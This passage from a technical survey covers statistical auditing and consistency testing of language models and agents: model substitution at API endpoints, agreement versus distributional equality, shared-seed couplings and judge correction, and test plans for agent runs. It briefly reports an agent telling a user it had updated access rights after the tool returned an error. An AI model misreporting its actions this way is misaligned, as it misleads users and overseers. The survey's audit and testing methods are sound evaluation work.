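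In simulations, the test used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and sampled ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each of the two systems being compared. With a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power was 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words). Its power was much lower against a mild reduction in precision from 32-bit to 16-bit. The test nearly always distinguished different models, except for close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

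Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

A difference doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model. One provider's Llama-3 8B was as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers still resembled Llama's and were only less varied. The test also has no tolerance for small differences, so with enough samples it would flag harmless ones too.

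### Audits since 2024

Later audits found that Model Equality Testing is weak when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 even when all the answers came from the quantized model, much lower than Gao and colleagues had reported with a similar setup.

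Log probabilities contain far more information than text. Some APIs return, with each token, the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. If the refund decision were a single token, one reply would reveal the 0.70 probability almost exactly. Estimating it to within 0.01 by counting took 26,492 answers under Hoeffding's inequality.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this a few times because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly. They then compare the averages from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times. In tests on 290 slightly altered models, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one with probability 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints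 they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

If the API returns only text, an auditor with the claimed model's weights can compute how probable that model finds each answer. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, does this in a way that allows for honest differences in settings:

1. It scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what the model would typically write.
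2. It chooses one sampling temperature for the whole batch so that the scores average out to about zero. This absorbs most of the effect of a provider's unusual settings, which shift all the answers together.
3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

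When a similar but cheaper or older model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution with probability 0.33 for one claimed model and 0.89 for another when answers were limited to 30 tokens. Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, never detected it. *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared to serve the models they claimed. But *API-TAIL* almost always missed one older release running with its developer's default settings, even when that release answered 25% of the requests.

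*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also tries to distinguish model substitution from a change of settings. Its audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time, but it flagged a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers users who can't control the prompts or the sampling, and uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service displays.

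Log probability tracking is therefore now better than Model Equality Testing where providers return log probabilities, as is *API-TAIL* for text from models whose weights are public. Model Equality Testing is still useful for a closed model that returns only text, because it needs only a trusted source of answers for comparison. An alternative is fingerprinting, which sends selected questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 18.67% and 4.67% for Model Equality Testing.

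They also audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Fingerprinting identified the wrong model at 11 of them.

### What a passed test licenses

Three of those endpoints were advertised as serving Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fingerprinting matched all three to that model, and Model Equality Testing found no difference from the official API on competition mathematics. But on a set of medical exam questions, the official API answered 84% correctly and the three resellers only about 37%. Model Equality Testing also detected a difference at all three on two sets of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues note that passing a test doesn't certify that an endpoint serves the model faithfully.

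If a test finds no difference on 25 randomly chosen prompts, the system could still differ from the genuine model on up to 11% of prompts from the same source, at 95% confidence, even if the test catches every difference on the prompts it covers. This bound does not hold if the provider recognizes audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests.

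A match in log probabilities on the prompt "x" is also evidence about other prompts, because most changes to a model's weights affect its output on every prompt. This argument depends on how models work, not on sampling, and it also fails if the provider treats "x" as a special case. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware more promising, because it can certify the code and weights that a server runs. In their test, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the provider has to agree to use it.

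Even for properties in the tested family, the tolerance limits which results carry over from the reference model to the new endpoint. Suppose the reference model's approval probabilities differ by 0.04 between the two refund phrasings, and the endpoint conforms to it within 0.02 on each phrasing. If one of the endpoint's probabilities is higher than the reference model's and the other is lower, its gap could be almost 0.08, above the shop's limit of 0.05. The tolerance would have to be 0.005 or less to guarantee a gap within that limit. Confirming conformance within 0.005 would take around 80,000 answers per phrasing from each model, even if the two were identical. Testing the gap directly on the endpoint takes about 20,000 answers per phrasing.

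## Agreement between answers and equality of answer distributions

A shop that wants a consistent assistant may want a customer who tries both phrasings to get the same decision twice, or it may want both phrasings to give customers the same chance of each decision. The first requirement is about the agreement probability, and the second is about the two answer distributions. An assistant can meet one requirement while clearly failing the other.

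### The two requirements as formulas

In HyperPCTL*, the model picks phrasing A or B at random in its first step. Let *agree* stand for "both paths reach approval, or both reach refusal, or both reach escalation". A requirement of 90% agreement between the phrasings is

```
P^(π₁,π₂)[ X A_π₁ ∧ X B_π₂ ∧ agree ]
    ≥ 0.9 · P^(π₁,π₂)[ X A_π₁ ∧ X B_π₂ ]
```

Equality of the distributions, with a tolerance of 0.05, is

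```
|  P^π₁[ X A_π₁ ∧ F approve_π₁ ] / P^π₁[ X A_π₁ ]
 − P^π₂[ X B_π₂ ∧ F approve_π₂ ] / P^π₂[ X B_π₂ ]  |  ≤  0.05
```

together with the same line for *refuse* and *escalate*. The noninterference formulas of Wang and colleagues also have one comparison per output. In the agreement formula, P draws a pair of paths, so the result depends on how two answers occur together. In the equality formula, each P draws a single path, and only the separate distributions matter.

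As before, the refund assistant meets the second requirement. It fails the first by a wide margin, because an answer to A and an answer to B agree with probability only 0.518. The difference in wording causes almost none of this disagreement, since two answers to A agree with probability 0.54 and two answers to B with probability 0.498.

Similarly, two independent fair coin flips have identical distributions but agree only half the time. Conversely, if one phrasing leads to approval with probability 0.9 and the other always does, the answers agree 90% of the time. Yet their distributions differ by 0.1, more than twice the difference for the refund assistant.

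High agreement between two independent answers implies that their distributions are close. Both answers have outcome i with probability pᵢqᵢ, which is at most the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ. Summed over all outcomes, these smaller values equal 1 minus the total variation distance, so agreement of 0.95 guarantees a distance of at most 0.05. But only a nearly deterministic assistant can reach such agreement. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same text, the two requirements are equivalent.

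### Three agreement rates as a test of equality

The two notions are linked by an identity. Multiplying out the squared differences between the distributions gives

`Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² = Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2·Σpᵢqᵢ`

The three sums on the right are the agreement within A, the agreement within B, and the cross-agreement. For the refund assistant,

`0.54 + 0.4984 − 2 · 0.518 = 0.0024`

which equals 0.04² + 0.02² + 0.02². The distributions are equal exactly when this number is zero. A tester can therefore check equality just by asking whether pairs of answers match, without a list of possible answers.

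*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, which came up earlier for its lower bound, uses this idea. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, analyze a version that draws m answers from each distribution and counts the matching pairs within each sample (C₁ and C₂) and across the samples (C₃). The statistic

`C₁ + C₂ − ((m−1)/m) · C₃`

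has an expected value of m(m−1)/2 times the squared distance. With 1,000 answers to each refund phrasing, the expected counts are about 270,000, 249,000 and 518,000, and the combination comes to only about 1,200.

The number of answers needed to detect such a small remainder depends heavily on how the tester forms the pairs. If the tester estimates the three agreement rates separately, with two new answers for every pair, telling 0.0024 from zero with error rates of 1% takes about 5.6 million pairs of each kind, or 34 million answers in total. About 7,000 answers per phrasing are enough if the tester instead compares all pairs from one set of answers.

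The difference arises because errors cancel. If the sample from A contains too many approvals, both the agreement within A and the cross-agreement rise, and the formula subtracts one from the other. When the distributions are equal, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. The original test in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* used separate samples for the cross-agreement, which made the proof easier but the estimate noisier. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that reusing the samples reduces the number needed to the minimum possible, up to a constant factor.

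Even so, the identity saves nothing when the outcomes are known. A direct comparison of approval rates detects the same difference with about 6,500 answers per phrasing. (Both figures are for telling these two phrasings from exactly equal ones. Checking a tolerance costs more, as before.)

The squared distance is also a poor measure of difference when there are very many possible answers. If each phrasing produces one of 500,000 equally likely texts and the two sets of texts don't overlap, the total variation distance is 1, but the squared distance is only 0.000004. The kernel test for APIs reduces this problem by replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity.

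### Pairing answers through shared randomness

All the agreement rates so far assume that the two answers are independent. Other ways of pairing the answers, called couplings, leave both distributions unchanged but can give very different agreement. For the refund phrasings, the best coupling works like this:

1. Draw a decision for phrasing A.
2. If it is a refusal or an escalation, use it for B too. If it is an approval, use it for B with probability 0.66/0.70.
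3. Otherwise, toss a fair coin to choose between refusal and escalation for B.

Phrasing B still leads to approval with probability 0.66, refusal with 0.22 and escalation with 0.12, but the two decisions now differ only 4% of the time. No coupling can make them differ less often, because A leads to approval 4 percentage points more often than B. In general, the total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability of disagreement under any coupling.

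This procedure has to know both distributions. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, study what two samplers can achieve if each knows only its own distribution and they share a source of random numbers. In Gumbel sampling, a common way to sample tokens, every option i gets a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the option with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. If both samplers use the same numbers, they agree with probability

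`Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)`

For the refund phrasings, the three terms are 0.66, 0.198 and 0.1. The same two distributions can therefore produce any of these agreement rates:

| How the answers are paired | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Coupling with the least agreement | 0.36 |
| Independent draws | 0.518 |
| Gumbel sampling with a shared seed | 0.958 |
| Coupling with the most agreement | 0.96 |

Shared numbers can't always come this close to the optimum. For example, three phrasings might each rule out a different one of three decisions and lead to the other two with probability 1/2 each. Any two phrasings could agree half the time if the third is ignored. But no decision is possible under all three, so at most one of the three pairs can agree on any one draw, and some pair agrees at most a third of the time. Moulton and Jiang (2018) proved in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard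 Index of Probability Distributions* that no sampling method gives a higher probability of agreement than the formula above on every pair of distributions.

Measuring a difference takes fewer answers with a shared seed. With Gumbel sampling, any seed that gives an approval under B also gives one under A, so estimating the gap in approvals to within 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 2,500 answers per phrasing instead of 28,800. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested this on pairs of language models that answered the same questions. Sharing the seed cut the number of samples by 40% for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and by up to 75% for more similar models, but made essentially no difference for very different models.

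The refund figures assume that the assistant samples its whole decision in one step. In a longer answer, one differing token can make the rest of the two texts differ. For a single-token decision, using log probabilities takes even less work than sampling with shared seeds, so shared seeds are most useful for longer answers from two similar sources.

To share a seed, the tester must either control the sampler, which usually means running the model, or have access to the next-token probabilities and do the sampling separately. Someone who only receives finished text from an API can do neither. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same distinction among methods for checking a provider's model. Tests on distributions need only samples, but a check with a known seed gives a dishonest provider far less room to cheat, because the seed makes the output nearly deterministic.

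Shared seeds can also cause problems because they change every quantity that depends on the pairing. With an agreement of 0.958 instead of 0.518, the identity would give an impossible squared distance of −0.88. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which three models are ranked by their win rates against each other, and the top model under independent draws differs from the top model under a shared seed.

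Testers who fix a seed to make an experiment reproducible may accidentally share it between answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. In twelve experiments with a separate seed for each answer, Ali detected no such pattern. When all questions in one pass shared a seed, a clear pattern appeared, because a draw that favored the letter B on one multiple-choice question also favored it on others. For a formula about independent runs, every answer needs its own seed. A requirement about answers with a shared seed needs a different model, in which a single path generates both texts side by side.

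A shop that runs its own model could also use coupling in deployment by deriving the seed from the order number. A customer who reworded a request would then usually get the same decision, while the probability of each decision across all customers would not change.

### When a judge decides whether two answers agree

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so a person or a second language model has to judge whether they mean the same. Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of the pairs that agree (its sensitivity) and 90% of the pairs that don't (its specificity). If the true agreement rate is θ, the judge reports

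`0.95·θ + 0.10·(1 − θ)`

on average. This overstates agreement when θ is below two thirds and understates it above. A perfectly consistent assistant would score 0.95.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

`θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

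The correction turns the reported cross-agreement rate of 0.540 back into (0.5403 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.518. The tester has to estimate the two error rates from human-labeled pairs, which adds uncertainty that sampling more answers can't remove. With 200 labeled pairs that agree and 200 that don't, the corrected rate is still uncertain by about ±0.03 at 95% confidence. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

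The identity is less sensitive to such errors, provided they are the same in all three comparisons:

| | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within A | 0.5400 | 0.5590 |
| Agreement within B | 0.4984 | 0.5236 |
| Cross-agreement | 0.5180 | 0.5403 |
| First two minus twice the third | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |

The constant part of the error cancels, and the judge only multiplies the result by 0.85. The result is still zero if the distributions are equal.

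However, a judge may well spot a difference in meaning more easily when the two answers respond to different wordings. If its specificity is 0.91 for cross-pairs and 0.90 for other pairs, the last entry in the table rises from 0.0020 to 0.0117. This difference of one percentage point in specificity adds four times the true squared distance. If the specificity for cross-pairs were 0.89, the entry would be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance.

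Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same weakness in comparisons of two models' accuracy. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is weak. On biology questions, the same judge gave a divisor of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. An estimate that uses one set of error rates for both models can then favor the less accurate model with high apparent confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, and the same advice applies to the three kinds of pairs.

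Another drawback of judging pairs is the number of them. With 7,000 answers per phrasing, there are 98 million. The judgments may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the judge accepts "a refund" as equivalent to both "a full refund" and "a refund minus shipping", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If one phrasing leads to "a full refund" half the time and "a refund minus shipping" the other half, and the other phrasing always leads to "a refund", the agreement rates are 0.5 within the first phrasing, 1 within the second and 1 between them, and the identity gives −0.5.

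Sorting each answer into a category avoids both problems and takes only 14,000 judgments. If the sorting errors depend only on the true category, they can make different distributions look the same, but they can't make equal distributions look different. When there are no natural categories, a tester can turn each answer into a vector and compare the two sets of vectors. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) does this with a standard test based on distances, using 100 answers per query.

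### What recent studies measured

Most of the recent figures on consistency are agreement rates. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models ten times how a given survey respondent would answer, using the same prompt and a low temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two surveys, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. Because the prompt stayed the same, these scores don't measure the effect of rewording.

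One measure in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) is the share of questions for which a set of paraphrases produces at least two different answers. If answers are sampled, this measure includes differences caused by chance as well as by wording. Five paraphrases with the same answer distribution as phrasing A would produce at least two different decisions 83% of the time. Another measure compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across paraphrases. A majority vote removes much of the chance variation, but it would also hide the refund assistant's gap, since approval is the majority answer under both phrasings. The paper also reports some distributional measures, such as entropy.

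*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) comes closest to separating the two effects. After subtracting the agreement expected by chance, GPT-5.4 agreed with itself at a rate of 0.272 when given the same prompt again and 0.248 when given a paraphrase. This drop of 0.024 is the kind of evidence needed to apply the identity, although the confidence intervals overlap. Testing whether the answer distributions are equal would also require the agreement between two answers to the paraphrased prompt.

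### Which requirement suits which purpose

Equality of distributions is the better requirement for fairness between customers and for keeping secrets, as the random lender and the coin-tossing program showed.

Even when both phrasings have equal chances of approval, a customer who is refused may object that an identical request could have been approved a minute later. Agreement between answers to the same phrasing measures how much the decision depends on luck, and it is only 0.54 for phrasing A. To address both complaints, a shop needs to limit the gap between phrasings and set a minimum for the agreement within each.

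More agreement between answers can make their distribution less accurate. Suppose 70% of a group support a policy, and a model has to simulate the members' answers one by one with no information that distinguishes them. Answering "support" every time gives perfect agreement between runs and matches 70% of the individuals, but it simulates a group with no opponents. Answering "support" at random 70% of the time reproduces the group's distribution but matches only 58% of the individuals on average. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that prompts which improve the match with individuals can worsen the match with the overall distribution.

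A model can meet either requirement and still give wrong answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of questions about legal documents, the model Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 of 30 questions, and six of those 28 answers were wrong. In a larger set of questions, unanimous answers were correct 86% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 92% for Claude Sonnet.

Disagreement is more informative about correctness than agreement. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives it with probability r, two answers agree with probability at least r². An agreement rate of 0.25 therefore means the model is right at most half the time, but a model that is always wrong can still have an agreement rate of 1.

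## Consistency requirements for agent runs and their sample cost

Suppose the shop lets its assistant look up orders, issue refunds and cancel shipments. A run then includes the customer's messages, the assistant's tool calls and their results, and it usually ends with changes to a database. We can write four requirements on such runs as formulas.

### All of k attempts succeed

*Pass^k*, a measure that comes from the simulated customer service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task and eight attempts, a requirement in HyperPCTL* is

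`P^(π₁,…,π₈)[ F ok_π₁ ∧ … ∧ F ok_π₈ ] ≥ 0.9`

where *ok* marks a final state that passes the task's checks. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, all eight succeed with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. To meet the requirement, each attempt must succeed with probability 0.987. For a single task, the formula therefore reduces to a PCTL threshold on one run, and the tester needs only a task that resets between attempts and a way to check the result.

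The reduction fails for an average over tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Quantitative Hyper-Logic, an outer expectation draws the task and inner expectations draw eight attempts at it. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, but Astra succeeded all 20 times on 231 tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 68. If every task had a 58% chance of success, both agents would almost certainly have failed at least once on every task.

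*τ-bench* estimates pass^k from n attempts with c successes as the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for k = 8 is 0.35. This estimator is unbiased, but it gives zero whenever c is below k, so Li and colleagues prefer (c/n)^k, which is biased upward. If a task's true success rate is 0.9, its true pass^20 is 0.12, but their estimator averages 0.26 over samples of 20 attempts. They also seem to have mixed the two methods. Their pass^20 for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly the share of tasks with 20 successes, which is the unbiased estimate, but their values for most other models are higher than those models' shares.

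*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures consistency across both repeated answers and variants of a question. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, clause order or images. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers per question and estimated the probability that all 16 answers would be correct if a model answered each question in a family four times.

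The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being correct, the result would have been 61%. The actual figure is higher because failures are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four tries at the same question, so it got most questions either always right or always wrong.

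Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. The questions also involve no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors.

### The same irreversible action

Two runs of the same task should not end with a refund in one and a cancelled order in the other. If the irreversible actions are *refund*, *cancel* and *reship*, the formula is

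```
P^(π₁,π₂)[ (F refund_π₁ ↔ F refund_π₂)
         ∧ (F cancel_π₁ ↔ F cancel_π₂)
         ∧ (F reship_π₁ ↔ F reship_π₂) ] ≥ 0.95
```

This requirement also needs HyperPCTL*, because it relates events at any time in one run to events at any time in the other. An agent can meet it only if it chooses the same combination of actions in at least 95% of runs. That combination may be wrong or consist of doing nothing, so the shop needs the first requirement as well.

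The labels have to be specific. With the labels as written, a run that refunds $20 agrees with one that refunds $200, and a run that issues one refund agrees with one that issues two. One could use a separate label for each combination of amount and number of refunds, or say that two runs match if their final database records are equal.

The agent's own account of what it did is not a safe source for the labels. Li and colleagues describe a run in which an employee asked for upgraded access rights, the tool returned an error, and the agent told the employee it had updated the access. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended normally and included at least one call to a tool that changes data, so a test that checked only for those two features would have accepted them.

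The tester therefore needs access to the database and should run the agent on a copy that can be reset. If two runs share a database, the order may already have a refund when the second run starts.

### Confirmation before payment

The shop also wants the agent, in each of two runs, to get the customer's confirmation before paying anything out. The confirmation may come at the third step in one run and the ninth in the other. A formula that compares the runs step by step, such as G(*confirm*_π₁ ↔ *confirm*_π₂), is false for this pair even though both runs are correct.

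But the requirement only concerns the order of events *within* each run:

```
P^(π₁,π₂)[ (¬pay_π₁ W confirm_π₁)
         ∧ (¬pay_π₂ W confirm_π₂) ] ≥ 0.99
```

W, or "weak until", works like U but also accepts a run in which neither event ever happens. Each half of the formula refers to only one run, so the runs do not need to be aligned. For a single task the runs are independent, so the requirement again reduces to a PCTL requirement that each run be correct with probability at least 0.995. The tester needs only an ordered log of confirmations and payments, and can reuse the logs from runs made for the first two requirements.

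The formula checks only the first payment. Adding G(*pay* → X(¬*pay* W *confirm*)) for each run covers later payments by requiring a new confirmation before each one. If the amounts have to match, the labels must include them.

Runs must be aligned when a formula compares events across them, for example when the second confirmation in one run must concern the same item as the second confirmation in the other. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) explains that the traces must be aligned at least at their visible events, with any number of hidden events in between. AHyperPCTL can express suitable delays, but the tool by Gerlach and colleagues can handle only a few states. With logged runs, it is easier to keep only the confirmations and payments and compare them position by position.

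### A private note that should make no difference

Halfway through a conversation, the agent retrieves an internal note that the customer rarely complains. The note should not affect what the agent does next. Comparing past conversations with and without such notes would be misleading, because customers who rarely complain may also have different requests.

Replay avoids this problem. The tester saves a conversation just after the note appears, makes a second version with an irrelevant note of similar length, and samples the next action many times from both. If *saved* marks the two versions and one step of the model is one whole action, HyperPCTL can express the requirement:

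```
∀σ ∀σ′ . (saved_σ ∧ saved_σ′) →
    P(X refund_σ) − P(X refund_σ′) ≤ 0.05
```

with a similar line for every other action. The tester must be able to submit an edited conversation history, including the earlier tool results, but doesn't have to execute the sampled actions. Each sample is therefore one call to the model and not a complete run.

A test of the next action can miss a delayed effect. If the agent looks up the order first in both versions, the next actions are identical even if the note later changes the refund. To detect this, the tester has to continue the runs, which also requires restoring the database and tools.

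The replay also covers only one moment in one conversation. Carelli and Finkbeiner's noninterference formula covers every moment by conditioning on the visible history, but it requires exact equality. Sampling also can't directly estimate the formula's conditional probabilities, because long conversations hardly ever repeat.

### What the formulas leave open

None of these logics determines what counts as *ok*, when a run is over, or which tasks to test. Each of these choices can change the result.

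**Labels.** For 477 of the 507 tasks, Li and colleagues check only the database, so an agent can pass by making the right refund even if it tells the customer something false about it. For the other 30, a language model also judges the final message, which introduces judge error. *Humanity's First Exam* counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of its runs, but this lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

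A test needs a limit on run length and a rule for runs that reach it. Li and colleagues allow at most ten further messages from the simulated customer and then apply the usual checks. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of tokens in only 2% of its answers to *Humanity's First Exam*, but these answers were spread over 15% of the families, and a single failure lowers the whole family's score.

**Tasks and customers.** Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks and 50% at booking tasks. A company whose requests are 90% retail and 10% booking would see a success rate of about 78%, and one with equal shares about 65%. The rate also depends on the simulated customers, which Li and colleagues made cooperative, with goals that never change. An automatic audit flagged 6% of these customers' messages as unsupported by the facts the customers had, but human reviewers agreed with only about half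 of the flags they examined.

### Exact checking on a cut tree

Exact checking has no sampling error, but for a language model it requires leaving out part of the system. LLMCHECKER, which Gross and colleagues used to compute the probability of male-leaning text, builds a tree of possible texts. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability α and at most k of them. It can also score the texts for other features, such as sentiment or similarity to a protected work.

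Cutting the tree works best when a model strongly prefers a few tokens. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of more than 90% on average for the Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to pass 90%. With the same opening and settings, the tree had about 17,000 states for Gemma-2B and 188,000 for Llama-2-7B.

In one experiment, the models continued the first words of the novel *Lolita* by five tokens, with α = 0.9 and k = 5. The probability that the generated text was more than 90% similar to the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B. Gross and colleagues conclude that the larger model reproduces the book more often.

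This is less certain because the discarded probability makes both values only lower bounds. The cut may have removed 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the total, and more where the cap of five tokens applies, and the removed part could contain more copies. The true value could therefore be as high as 0.74 for Gemma-7B and 0.47 for Gemma-2B, so the two ranges overlap. The ranking is plausible because close copying probably does follow the likely tokens, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Computing the probability of reaching a dead end would also give an upper bound for each model.

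In another experiment, with two tokens of text from Gemma-2B and α = 0.9, raising the cap k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability of male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005.

For comparison, 10,000 sampled continuations would estimate the full model's copying probability to within about 0.01 at 95% confidence. The cut is an even bigger problem for safety requirements on agents. To prove that a forbidden action has a probability below 0.005 within 50 tokens, the tool could discard at most 0.01% of the probability at each token, and the limit would be lower still for an agent's run, which has thousands of tokens.

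Exact checking is more practical when each step is a whole decision in a small environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that checks PCTL requirements in this setting, but the tool doesn't cover agents that use the conversation so far.

### Other tools for agents

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is the dominant language for specifying what agents must do. It is mostly used for single runs. Most of the tools the survey lists use linear temporal logic, and one, ProbGuard, uses PCTL to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

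Some recent work tests agents statistically. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies the statistical model checker MultiVeStA to a social simulation with and without one language model agent. Twenty simulations were enough for each version, but they took about two seconds without the language model and two and a half hours with it. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether a new version of an agent succeeds less often than the old one by more than a tolerance, and can return an inconclusive result if the evidence is insufficient. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests on repeated runs to find individual tasks where an agent has become more or less consistent. The last two papers compare success rates, so they test simple probabilistic hyperproperties, but they don't provide a logic for stating others.

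*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) studies a non-probabilistic policy under which information that an agent has no authority to use for a purpose must not influence what it discloses. A violation can be detected only by comparing two runs that have the same authorized information but lead to different disclosures. A monitor that observes one run can enforce the policy only by also blocking harmless disclosures, for example every disclosure after the agent has read something unauthorized. None of the systems the paper surveys can enforce the policy exactly. None of this work evaluates a formula such as the one for irreversible actions on sampled pairs of agent runs.

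### What a test plan costs

Suppose the shop uses Wald's sequential test for one task, with error rates of 1%. It has to decide which agents should fail and which should pass, leaving an indifference region in between. The run counts for the first three requirements are averages for an agent that barely deserves to pass. The count for the last requirement assumes that the note has no effect.

| Requirement | Logic | Access | Should fail | Should pass | Samples |
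|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight successes | PCTL, for one task | resettable task, checks | 0.90 | 0.976 | 790 runs |
| Same irreversible action | HyperPCTL* | database | 0.95 | 0.99 | 360 runs |
| Confirmation first, in both runs | PCTL, for one task | ordered log | 0.99 | 0.998 | 1,900 runs |
| Note has no effect | HyperPCTL | editable history | gap of 0.07 | gap of 0.03 | 2,300 calls |

The first three tests can share runs, so one task takes about 1,900 runs and 2,300 single calls. The third requirement could be tested with only 917 runs by accepting the agent if none contains a violation. But an agent with one violation per thousand runs, a fifth of the allowed rate, would then fail this test about 60% of the time.

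Li and colleagues published each model's token use, and they estimated costs from the lowest suitable prices on 20 September 2026. The next table applies their averages to the plan.

| Model | Tokens per run | Cost per run | One task | Twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 223,000 | $0.08 | $165 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 225,000 | $0.17 | $350 | $7,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 394,000 | $0.32 | $660 | $13,200 |

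Twenty tasks require 38,000 runs and 46,000 single calls, or about 9 billion tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Most of these tokens are repeated input, because the agent rereads the conversation at every step. Providers charge much less for input they have stored from an earlier call. For Astra, the price is $0.50 per million tokens instead of $5. The estimates exclude the simulated customer, the judge and the servers.

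The shop needs the full number of runs only for tasks that the agent handles well. If it succeeds in 58% of attempts at a task, the first test rejects it after about eight runs.

The plan gives a separate verdict for each of the twenty tasks. If the shop only needs averages over all requests, it can draw a new task for each group of runs. The first three requirements then take about 3,000 runs in total, or around $500 with GPT-6 Astra. However, an agent could pass this test even if it always paid without confirmation on one kind of request, as long as that kind made up at most 0.2% of all requests.

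## Temperature, serving and model updates

The run counts in the shop's test plan are valid only if the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The sampling settings determine that distribution. The provider's servers can make the draws depend on each other, and a model update can change the distribution during a test.

### The same preferences at different temperatures

A language model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i. The temperature T controls how the sampler turns these scores into probabilities:

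`P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)`

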